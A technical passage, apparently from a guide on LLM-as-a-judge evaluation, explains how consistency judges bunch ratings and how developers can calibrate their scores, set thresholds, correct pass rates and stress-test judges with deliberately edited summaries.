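Ratings can also bunch at the center of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score drawings of clocks, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0, for a drawing unrecognizable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The test had 597 drawings, about 100 at each level.

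GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 worst drawings and a 4 to 60 of the 100 best. It gave a 5 to only 22 of the best drawings but to 26 that deserved a 4, so it was able to use the top score but often didn't give it to the drawings that deserved it.

This problem did not show up in a common measure of accuracy. GPT-5 was within one point of the right score 92 percent of the time, about as often as a vision model trained on such drawings, which had no similar bias at the ends of the scale. A developer who checks a consistency judge with this measure could miss that the judge rarely gives the lowest score to a summary full of invented claims.

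Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each level. Its accuracy rose from 22 to 52 percent on the best drawings, but only from 35 to 41 percent on the worst. Removing the medical terms from the prompt made the ratings worse overall, so excessive caution about medical judgments doesn't seem to be the cause.

Rating drawings is quite different from checking a text, and Girrbach and colleagues found that scores bunched near the top of the scale instead. In both cases, though, the judge used too little of the scale and scored bad work too high.

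### Reading the probabilities behind a rating

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token before it writes one. A developer with access to these probabilities can use all of them instead of only the rating the model writes. G-Eval, a 2023 method for judging generated text, introduced the version that many evaluators now use. It multiplies each possible rating by its probability and adds the results:

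> expected rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

Suppose a judge's most likely rating for two summaries is 4, but with different doubts:

| | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Expected rating | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.85 |
| Summary B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.4 | 0.60 |

If the judge wrote its most likely rating, both summaries would get a 4 and the difference between them would be lost. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same argument more generally.

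The expected rating usually works better than the most likely rating. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on pairs of answers where people preferred one. The expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. In one benchmark, GPT-4o's most likely ratings were equal for 17 percent of the pairs. The expected value was right for about 72 percent of those pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

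*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for small models on several tasks, including summaries. It also tested scales ending at 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100. Each scale was the best for at least one of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, so there is no reason to expect a 100-point scale to work better than a five-point one.

Expected ratings sometimes do worse than the numbers a model writes. In the tests by Girrbach and colleagues, the expected ratings of Qwen3 14B had an average correlation of 0.29 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.53 for the numbers it wrote. Developers should also check how their model writes "10". Some models write it as two tokens, "1" and "0", so the probability of the first token can't distinguish a rating of 1 from 10.

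Asking for reasoning first makes the probabilities less useful, because the reasoning has usually determined the rating by the time the model writes the number. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the average spread of GPT-4o's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate without reasoning (79.3 percent) than with it (72.7 percent).

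This is a weak argument for dropping the reasoning from a consistency check, because these judges were choosing the answer people would prefer. A consistency judge has to find each claim in the source. In the study of clinical notes, the best single prompt for omissions was useless until the model could write out its reasoning. Instead of dropping the reasoning, a developer can let the judge reason several times and average the ratings, although this costs more.

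An expected rating can also hide uncertainty. If a judge gives a 50 percent probability to both 1 and 5, perhaps because the rating depends on whether a dose is wrong, the expected rating is 3. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 produces the same expected rating. Someone needs to check the dose in the first summary, so the spread is worth recording as well as the average.

### Correcting for favorite numbers

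Some of the bunching may come from a model's general preference for certain numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured this preference by asking five small open models for a random number within the rating scale. On a scale of 1 to 5, an unbiased model would pick each number with probability 0.2, but Llama and Prometheus, for example, favored the highest number.

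They then reduced the probability of each model's favorite numbers when it rated a text:

> corrected weight = P(rating) × (fair probability / probability as a random number)^λ

Here λ sets the strength of the correction, and the developer chooses it using labelled examples. The corrected weights are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model picks 5 as its random number with a probability of 0.4 and 4 with a probability of 0.2. If it rates a summary 5 with a probability of 0.6 and 4 with a probability of 0.4, the correction with λ = 1 halves the weight of the 5 relative to the 4. The probabilities become 0.43 for the 5 and 0.57 for the 4, and the expected rating falls from 4.6 to 4.43.

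The correction worked best when the request for a random number came after the instructions for the rating task. On ratings of news summaries' coherence, it raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.34 to 0.38 and improved results for four of the five models. The average squared error fell by about half.

The correction did little for ratings of helpfulness, where the correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. Most of the models gave too many answers a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they didn't pick 3 unusually often when choosing a random number, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. A model's bias toward certain numbers therefore explains only some of the bunching. Asato and colleagues didn't test consistency ratings or large models.

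### From a rating to a probability

To estimate the probability that an output is consistent, the developer should ask the judge a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the source support every claim in the output?", and read the probability of "yes". An expected rating of 0.85 does not mean that the output has an 85 percent chance of being consistent.

Girrbach and colleagues tested this kind of score for general quality. For some models, it ranked pairs of answers about as well as expected ratings did. But most scores were close to 0 or 1, so they matched graded human ratings less well. This matters less for consistency, which is a yes-or-no question. The scores still need checking against human labels, because a judge that answers "yes" with a probability of 0.99 may be wrong far more than 1 percent of the time.

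Liu and colleagues combined the probabilities from six judges, training a small model to weight each judge on each example. In the main test, the combined scores had an average rank correlation of 0.383 with human ratings, compared with 0.304 when all six judges counted equally. The best single judge for each test reached 0.341, and the difference from 0.383 could be due to chance. The method multiplies the judges' probabilities, so one judge that gives the right score a probability near zero can rule it out for the whole group.

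### Scores from inside the model

A judge may also encode information about a summary that its rating doesn't reflect. In November 2026, Haldar and colleagues looked for such information in two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, while the models rated the summaries in *SummEval*. They recorded each model's activations just before it gave a rating and broke them down into simpler features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. They then selected a few dozen features that were active more often for good summaries than for bad ones, or the reverse.

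Next, they trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the experts' ratings from these features, using 1,280 summaries for training and 320 for testing. The probe agreed with the experts better than the judge's own rating did in seven of eight cases. The judge's rating here was G-Eval's expected value, rounded to a whole number.

The exception was Gemma 3 on consistency, where the model's own ratings agreed with the experts more than the probe did (0.639 against 0.557, where 0 is again chance). For Qwen 3.5, the probe did better on consistency, at 0.694 against 0.532 for the model's ratings. With one result in each direction, the case for reading consistency from a model's activations is still weak.

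The largest gains were on fluency, where the judges' ratings agreed with the experts' less than expected by chance, partly because the judges used the scale differently. The median expert rating was 5 for 86 percent of the summaries, while Gemma 3 matched the experts on only 13 percent. Before rounding, both judges' ratings had a modest positive correlation with the experts', so the judges ranked the summaries better than their agreement scores suggest.

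The probes also had the advantage of learning from the experts' ratings, unlike the judges. When Haldar and colleagues fitted the judges' ratings to the experts' in the same way, the gap on fluency narrowed but did not close. Summaries of the same articles, by the same systems, could appear in both the training and test data, which may have made the probes look better than they would on new material.

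Probes also had mixed results in tests by Girrbach and colleagues. A probe on the model Phi-4 picked the preferred answer 80 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the model's written ratings. But the probe's scores correlated less well with graded ratings, averaging 0.46 compared with 0.59 for the written ratings.

A probe needs hundreds of human labels and access to the model's activations, which companies don't usually provide for closed models. A developer who has that many labels should first try using them to adjust the judge's ordinary scores, which is simpler and works with any model.

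## Calibrating the score against human labels and setting a threshold

A score of 0.8 is calibrated if about 80 percent of the outputs that receive it are consistent by human labels. A developer can calibrate a share of claims, an expected rating or the probability of "yes" using a sample of outputs that have both a judge's score and a human label.

### Good ranking and good calibration

A judge can rank outputs perfectly and still give misleading scores. If it gives every consistent output 0.4 and every inconsistent one 0.3, a developer with a pass mark of 0.5 would reject everything. Scores can also be calibrated but fail to separate consistent outputs from inconsistent ones, as when 55 percent of outputs are consistent and the judge gives every output 0.55.

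*Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports tests of Jev, the decision model that DeepEval can use. On a benchmark with only 12 hallucinations, Jev ranked a hallucination above a sound reply 97.6 percent of the time, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.52.

To check calibration, a developer groups outputs by score and compares each group's score with the share that people called consistent. Here is an invented set of 20 summaries:

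| Judge's score | Summaries | Consistent by human labels | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

This is a reliability table. Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so each row usually covers a range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and uses the average score in it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each row:

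> ECE = (10 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.10) / 20 = 0.15

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each score and its label, where 1 means consistent and 0 means inconsistent. The ten summaries scored 0.9 contribute 7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9² = 2.50, and the other two rows contribute 1.25 and 0.85:

> Brier score = (2.50 + 1.25 + 0.85) / 20 = 0.23

Lower is better for both measures. Replacing the three scores with the observed shares would reduce the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.205. Giving every summary 0.55, the overall share of consistent ones, would also reduce the ECE to 0, but the Brier score would rise to about 0.25. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score therefore penalizes a judge that can't tell outputs apart. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) explains that the Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so a judge gets the best expected score by reporting the probability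 it actually assigns.

Both numbers are unreliable on a sample this small. Even if the judge's 0.9 were exactly right, there would be about a 7 percent chance that seven or fewer of the ten summaries were consistent.

### Labelling the sample

The labels determine what the score means, so a developer has to choose the labelling rule first. Even with its date corrected, the clinic summary passes under a lenient rule and fails under a strict one, so a score fitted to labels from one rule would be wrong for a developer who wanted the other.

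A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down how to label platitudes, unstated inferences and omissions, with an example of each. Omissions that only lower coverage get a separate label.
2. Draw outputs at random from those the judge will grade in practice.
3. Have two people label every output separately, without seeing the judge's score.
4. Measure their agreement, then have them settle the disagreements. If they disagree about the rule and not about the text, rewrite the rule and label again.
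5. Fit the correction on some of the outputs and check it on the rest. All outputs written from the same source should go into the same part.

Simple agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two people label 200 outputs and agree on 88 percent of them. If each calls 81 percent consistent, they would agree on 69 percent by chance (0.81² + 0.19²). The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, removes that part:

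> kappa = (0.88 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) = 0.61

Borderline claims often cause the disagreement, as they did in *FaithBench*.

Wrong labels can make the better judge look worse. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra on 3,000 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark for judging whether evidence supports an answer. With the benchmark's labels, Jev had the better Brier score, 0.196 against 0.213. A team member then rechecked the disputed answers in a subset of 240, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. With the corrected labels, GPT-6 Astra had the better score on that subset, 0.032 against 0.062. Of the 26 answers that both judges got wrong according to the benchmark, 24 had labels that the evidence didn't support.

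The number of inconsistent outputs in the sample matters more than the sample's total size. If a developer labels 100 outputs and only ten are inconsistent, the judge's false-pass rate has to be estimated from those ten. If the judge passes five of them, its actual false-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 76 percent. A developer can label extra low-scoring outputs to find more errors, but must then weight the sample to restore the original proportions.

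### Fitting a correction

*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) describes the two standard corrections. Logistic scaling, also known as Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

> calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

For the 20 invented summaries, the best fit is about *a* = 3.69 and *b* = −2.39. This fit changes scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.72, 0.55 and 0.22.

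Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower calibrated one. Here it returns the observed shares of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20, because they already rise with the score. If four of the five summaries scored 0.7 had been consistent, their share of 0.80 would have exceeded the 0.70 of the next higher-scoring group. The method would then have merged the two groups and given both 11/15, or 0.73.

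Neither correction makes a judge better at ranking outputs. If a judge gives most outputs a 4 out of 5, calibration can show how a 4 corresponds to human labels, but it can't separate the good outputs from the bad ones within that group.

Even a small labelled sample can improve calibration. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), 50 labelled examples substantially reduced the calibration error for answers to mathematics questions, and isotonic regression often reduced it most. But isotonic regression can overfit a small sample more easily than logistic scaling, which fits only two parameters. With only about 100 labels, logistic scaling is the safer first choice, and a comparison on held-out outputs can show whether isotonic regression does better.

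A low average calibration error can also hide a large error in one range of scores. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), a study of machine-learning predictions in general, logistic scaling cut the ECE from 0.157 to 0.039 and isotonic regression cut it to 0.032, but the gap in the worst group rose from 0.36 to 0.46 and 0.48 respectively. A developer should therefore check the row of the reliability table nearest the planned threshold as well as the average.

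### Studies of consistency scores

Few studies calibrate consistency scores specifically, and their results are mixed. *Just Ask Jev* found that Jev's answers to a general yes-or-no question had an expected calibration error of 0.066 to 0.116 on claim-checking and summary benchmarks without correction. That average gap of 7 to 12 points is tolerable for comparing systems but large when the pass mark is 0.95.

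Li and colleagues tried temperature scaling, a simpler form of logistic scaling that uses one number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. On HaluEval, it made Jev's probabilities much less extreme and cut the log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, from 0.496 to 0.304 on held-out answers. On two sets of answer pairs, where Jev chose the better answer, the same method slightly increased the loss. Some of the gain on HaluEval may reflect wrong labels, because a judge that is confidently right looks overconfident when the label is wrong.

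In *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026) adjusted a model's scores to match human ratings of faithfulness. They grouped summaries with similar content and fitted a separate isotonic curve to each group, since a score of 0.7 might mean different things for news and medicine. They describe the calibrated scores as better on both expected calibration error and Brier score, but their table shows that only the calibration error improved, from 0.017 to 0.007, while the Brier score worsened from 0.052 to 0.060. An older method that replaces scores with group averages improved both, to 0.010 and 0.047.

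Calibration can also depend on whether a score measures support or the absence of contradiction. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* scored claims in biographies by comparing them with other answers from the same model. Across five models, the expected calibration error was 0.10 to 0.15 when the score measured whether those answers entailed a claim, and 0.16 to 0.61 when it measured whether they avoided contradicting it. The error was probably higher in the second case because an answer that never mentions a false claim doesn't contradict it. The labels recorded whether claims were true, so the figures may differ for consistency with a source.

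### What happened with essay graders

Uncorrected judges can give very different scores to the same essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the main hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, then had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. All 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who looked only at correlations would have missed this 219-point gap.

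New versions of a model also changed the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. All five version changes in the study produced shifts too large to be due to chance.

Averaging scores over repeated calls removes random variation, but it doesn't correct a model's tendency to mark too harshly or too leniently, because that tendency is present in every call. Each model's scores became very stable after one or two calls but stayed too high or too low.

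Human-scored essays, known as anchors, help more. Sunkavalli measured each judge's average error on the anchors and subtracted it from that judge's other scores:

| Anchor essays | Typical error on other essays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 191 points |
| 10 | 167 points |
| 30 | 162 points |
| 100 | 160 points |

Most of the benefit came from the first ten anchors. With 100 anchors, fitting a straight line reduced the error to 154 points, while a more flexible method overfitted and left it at 178. The remaining error comes from disagreements about individual essays, which no general adjustment can remove. Some of it may be noise in the human scores, because each Brazilian essay had only one score.

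The error that remains after calibration can still put essays on the wrong side of a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays before calibration. After calibration with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

Sunkavalli designed these tests of remedies after registering the study, so they are more exploratory than the results on severity. Essay quality is also more subjective than consistency, and the gaps between consistency judges may be smaller. But rescoring a fixed set of outputs after each model update takes little work. In the essay study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time, and the smallest change took about 100 essays to detect.

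### Choosing the threshold from costs

Once a score is a probability, the threshold follows from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. If an output has a probability *p* of being consistent, passing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false pass. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false alarm. Passing is cheaper when:

> p > cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false alarm)

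A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a false pass and a false fail are equally bad. A threshold of 0.7 implies that a false pass is a little over twice as bad as a false fail. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 0.9.

Uncalibrated scores can lead to the wrong decision even when the two kinds of error are weighted correctly. Suppose a false pass is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 0.75. Using the raw scores in the invented set, a developer would pass the ten summaries scored 0.9. Three of these are inconsistent, and four of the rejected summaries are consistent, so the weighted error is 3 × 3 + 4 = 13. After calibration, no group reaches 0.75, and rejecting all 20 summaries gives a weighted error of only 11. The judge isn't good enough to pass any summary by itself for this job.

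The formula changes if a person reviews every rejected output, because a review costs the same whether or not it finds an error. The threshold is then 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a false pass. If a wrong date costs a patient $40 in travel and lost time and a review costs $2, the clinic should publish a summary without review only if its score is above 0.95. This assumes the reviewer would catch the error.

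When the consequences of some errors are hard to put into numbers, a hospital may prefer to require that the judge catch 90 percent of inconsistent notes. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) describes a way to do this using only known bad outputs. With 59 inconsistent notes, the hospital would use their sixth-highest consistency score as the threshold and send every new note with that score or lower to review. On average this catches 90 percent of inconsistent notes, as long as future errors resemble those in the 59. It doesn't limit false alarms, so the hospital also has to check how many good notes would go to review.

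Thresholds don't transfer well between datasets. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the tuned threshold was 0.918 on one fact-checking dataset and 0.405 on another, with the same method and target. Fox and colleagues had to reset their thresholds for real clinical notes. Even when the kind of document stays the same, a new model writing it may make fewer or subtler errors, and either change alters what a given score means.

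### Correcting a reported pass rate

A pass rate includes the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of a system's outputs, and labelled examples show that it passes 95 percent of good outputs and 55 percent of bad ones. The 90 percent is a mixture of the two:

> 0.90 = 0.95 × true rate + 0.55 × (1 − true rate)
>
> true rate = (0.90 − 0.55) / (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.875

So about 87.5 percent of the outputs are consistent. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). This judge's uncorrected rate is too high when fewer than about 92 percent of outputs are consistent, and too low when more are.

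The correction also adds uncertainty, because the 95 and 55 percent are estimates. If the judge graded 1,000 outputs, the uncorrected 90 percent has a margin of error of about 2 points. If those estimates came from 100 good and 100 bad labelled outputs, the corrected rate by Lee and colleagues' formula is 87.5 percent, with a margin of about 11 points.

The developer would do better to ignore a judge this lenient. Having people label 200 randomly chosen outputs and reporting the share that was consistent would give a margin of error under 5 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they compared gave a more precise corrected estimate than the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1 mini did on another benchmark. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs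 must be right more than about 85 percent of the time before it can help.

The correction is more useful when a developer already has labels and wants to reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the share of good outputs changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates often change when the writing model changes. If a new model makes subtler errors and the judge passes 65 percent of its bad outputs, a pass rate of 90 percent means that only 83 percent of the outputs are consistent.

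*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can reverse a comparison. The correction divides by the judge's pass rate for good outputs minus its pass rate for bad ones, which is 0.40 in the example above. When this difference is near zero, the judge can barely tell good outputs from bad ones, and the correction is useless. On biology questions, one judge had a difference of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler applied error rates from one model's answers to both models, one comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. A developer should therefore label some outputs from every model in a comparison.

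The error rates must also be measured on the same unit as the pass rate. Error rates for single claims can't correct a pass rate for whole summaries. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that if a judge that misses most failures reports none, the true failure rate could still be almost anything, and only human labels can narrow it down.

### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered estimation uses human labels to correct the judge's average directly. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the judge grades both that sample and the rest:

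> estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. On 100 labelled ones it passes 91 percent, while people pass 86 percent. The judge's pass rate is 5 points too high on the labelled sample, so the estimate is 90 − 5 = 85 percent. A refined version reduces the influence of a weak judge by multiplying both of the judge's rates by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the estimate uses only the human labels.

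*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted this method to estimate the share of top results that are relevant in Amazon product search. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 300 more queries reduced it to 3.45, about as much as 20 more human-labelled queries would. Using 60,000 queries instead of 300 didn't reduce it further. One table in the paper gives 3.50 for the larger set and another gives 4.45, which would be no improvement on the human labels alone.

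They also used the method to choose between two ways of rewriting customers' searches, with 100 labelled queries and 8,400 unlabelled ones. For the top four results, under a strict definition of relevance, the first version scored higher, by an estimated 60.3 to 59.4 percent, and it also did better in a later trial with real customers. On the judge's verdicts alone, the second version had scored slightly higher. But the first version was also ahead on the human labels alone, by 65.7 to 63.6 percent, so the example doesn't show that the judge's verdicts were needed.

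This method suits a developer who can label a fresh random sample of the outputs being reported. Fiedler found it more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge is weak. However, Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different share of good outputs from the set being reported, so an old set of labels isn't suitable.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

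A developer can also use a threshold on the judge's confidence to decide which outputs to give a more expensive check. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its probability was high and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's. Jev alone cost less than 0.5% as much as GPT-6 Astra.

On HaluEval, with a threshold of 0.9, GPT-6 Astra had to check only 17 percent of the answers. The combination kept 99.8 percent of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at a fifth of the price. This result is the closest to consistency checking, but it may be slightly optimistic because Li and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on the same answers they used to measure accuracy.

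A stricter test, designed before any models were run on it, used 570 pairs of answers to questions in fields such as mathematics, science and coding, where Jev is weak. The threshold for each of two datasets was set from 100 labelled pairs. The combination of Jev and GPT-6 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for Jev alone. But it had to send 74 percent of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra and saved only a quarter of the cost.

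Their method for choosing the threshold is useful for other judges too. They wanted to lose no more than 2 points of accuracy. In simulations, the cheapest threshold that met this target on the labelled sample missed it on new items 40 to 50 percent of the time. They then required a pessimistic estimate of the loss, allowing for the small sample, to stay within 2 points. With about 100 labels, this reduced the failure rate to about 5 percent.

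Escalation can't correct an error that the first judge makes confidently. Across three benchmarks, Jev was completely certain about 2,332 items and right on 97.8 percent of them by the benchmarks' labels. GPT-6 Astra got the same items right and wrong, with two exceptions, so sending these items to it would have changed almost nothing. People should therefore check a random sample of the confident passes as well as the uncertain cases.

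On some tasks, a judge's confidence does not indicate whether its verdict is correct. When Li and colleagues had Jev look for hallucinations in general responses without any source text, its confidence was no higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found a similar problem in judges of search results, which were about as confident when they wrongly called a result relevant as when they were right. Before relying on escalation, a developer should use the labelled sample to check that the judge's errors fall mostly among its uncertain verdicts.

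## Testing the judge before relying on it

A labelled sample shows how often a judge is wrong but rarely why, because it may contain only one or two errors of any kind. A developer can test for specific weaknesses by taking outputs that a person has confirmed as clean and making one known change to each.

### One edit at a time

Here is a clean summary of the clinic's notice:

> The clinic's vaccine refrigerator failed on 3 March. Staff discarded all 120 doses. The manufacturer will replace the unit by 20 March. Until then patients should go to the county hospital.

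The notice supports all four claims, so the summary scores 1.0 under both standards. It contains four of the notice's five facts, so its coverage is 0.8. Each edit should change the scores as follows:

| Edit | New text | Support | Contradiction | Coverage | What a wrong score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a number | "by 30 March" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6 | The judge skims over details |
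| Reverse a relation | "go to the clinic, not the county hospital" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6 | The judge matches words without checking how they relate |
| Drop a qualifier | No "until then" | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.7 | The judge, or the step that lists claims, ignores conditions |
| Delete a needed fact | No last sentence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | The judge counts omissions as errors, or the coverage check misses them |
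| Add a platitude | "Safe vaccine storage is important." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | The judge doesn't recognize platitudes |
| Add a likely inference | "The heat had spoiled the doses." | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | The judge treats likely conclusions as certain |
| Add a true fact | "Most refrigerated vaccines must stay between 2 and 8°C." | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | The judge relies on its own knowledge |

These scores assume that the grader leaves platitudes out of the count, fails likely inferences and gives half credit for a partly stated fact. A developer whose grader uses other rules should work out the expected scores before running the test. The developer should think especially carefully about how to score the dropped qualifier, because some people would say that permanent advice contradicts the notice.

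The test also needs a control that should not change any score, such as a paraphrase of the clean summary. If a score does change, the judge is reacting to style or its scores are varying at random. Grading the clean summary several times will show which.

The judge's verdict on each claim matters as well as the total score, because a judge that fails the correct claim about the 120 doses and passes the claim with the wrong date still gives the expected 0.75.

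With 30 clean outputs and seven edits, the developer has 210 edited outputs to grade. If the judge catches all 30 swapped numbers, it could still miss up to about 10 percent of such errors in general. (After *n* successes and no failures, 3/*n* is a rough upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence.)

A program can make the simplest edits. *BabelJudge* (2026) changes numbers, removes names, shuffles sentences, and truncates text or pads it with repetition, using the same code for many languages. Reversing a relation convincingly takes a person or a model. In *C2-Faith* (2026), a model replaced one step in a correct chain of reasoning with a plausible but illogical one. Judges' accuracy ranged from 81 to 100 percent depending on the type of edit, so reporting accuracy for each type is better than averaging across them.

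### Adding errors in known amounts

A developer can also add more and more errors to an answer and check whether its score falls steadily. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues tested several methods this way in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (2025). They took 100 questions with correct answers and made five versions of each answer.

The first version of the answer was a paraphrase. To make the others, a program picked out the facts in the answer and skipped any that shared words with the question. A model ranked the remaining facts by importance, and the program divided the top 80 percent into four groups. A model then altered one more group in each successive version. In an answer about American independence, 4 July 1776 became 5 August 1776 and then 5 August 1781, and by the last version the new country was no longer under Spanish rule. According to Gatti Pinheiro's blog post about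 the study, *Can We Trust the Judges?*, the last version had 80 percent of its facts changed.

A good score should fall as the level rises, so the ideal correlation is −1:

| Method | Correlation with error level | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating by six open models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Ragas' factual correctness score, with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims listed by an open model and checked by an inference model | −0.82 to −0.83 | −0.94 to −0.96 |

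The Ragas score, which compares an answer's claims with a reference answer, fell from about 1 to about 0.2, matching the 20 percent of facts left unchanged. Ratings from Prometheus, a model trained for grading, changed much less because it rated correct answers too low and wrong ones too high.

Direct rating probably did worse because the rater has to turn an impression of the whole answer into a number, while the other methods count errors. The test also favors counting, since its levels depend on how many facts were changed. Giving the lowest score to any answer with a wrong date may be sensible, but a rater that does this can't lower the score further when there are more errors.

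Some of the difference comes from how the model is used. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of −0.74 when it rated answers directly and −0.83 when it only listed the claims for the inference model. But all the direct raters were open models, and Gharsallah and colleagues didn't test step-by-step reasoning, so a current judge might do much better.

### Choosing the better of two responses

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can choose the better of two responses written from a source. It has 2,000 pairs in eight groups. The judge should first consider whether it was right to answer or refuse, then whether the response is faithful to the source, then whether it is complete, and finally whether it is concise.

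The judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time:

> consistent accuracy = pairs judged correctly in both orders / all pairs

Suppose a judge is right in both orders for 60 of 100 pairs, in only one order for 30 and in neither for 10. Its ordinary accuracy is 75 percent, but its consistent accuracy, which counts only the pairs it gets right in both orders, is 60 percent. Guessing would give a consistent accuracy of 25 percent.

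The best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 55.3 percent. This average is a poor measure of consistency grading, because o1 scored 84.4 percent on the faithfulness of answers, 59.2 percent on the faithfulness of summaries and only 15.3 percent on the conciseness of answers. MiniCheck, a much smaller checker, scored 70.4 percent on the faithfulness of summaries, higher than o1.

The judges also made some correct choices for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct choices. When only choices based on the right criterion counted, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average.

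### Newer tests that edit the source

Newer models do fairly well at finding a planted contradiction. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) changed one fact in the source passages for each of 300 questions and had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write answers from the altered passages. In one case, a 48 percent rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35 percent. The same three models then judged the answers against the original passages. This method puts the errors in natural sentences, where they may be harder to spot than errors inserted into a finished text.

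Across the nine combinations of writer and judge, F1 ranged from 80 to 88 percent. The judges caught 85 percent of the answers that simply repeated the false fact, but only 67 percent of those that gave both the true and the false version.

A person reviewed 25 of the judges' many apparent false alarms and found no clear mistakes by the judge. In 22 cases the answer contained a real error that the researchers hadn't planted, in two the label was wrong, and one case was unclear. A developer should therefore check apparent false alarms by hand before changing the judge's prompt to prevent them.

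Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) also edited the source in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*. They built a radiologist-checked dictionary of 247 terms with replacements that change a report's meaning, such as replacing "mild" with "severe". A program substituted terms or removed findings in 300 reports. Six models then summarized the original and edited reports for patients, and GPT-5 compared the results.

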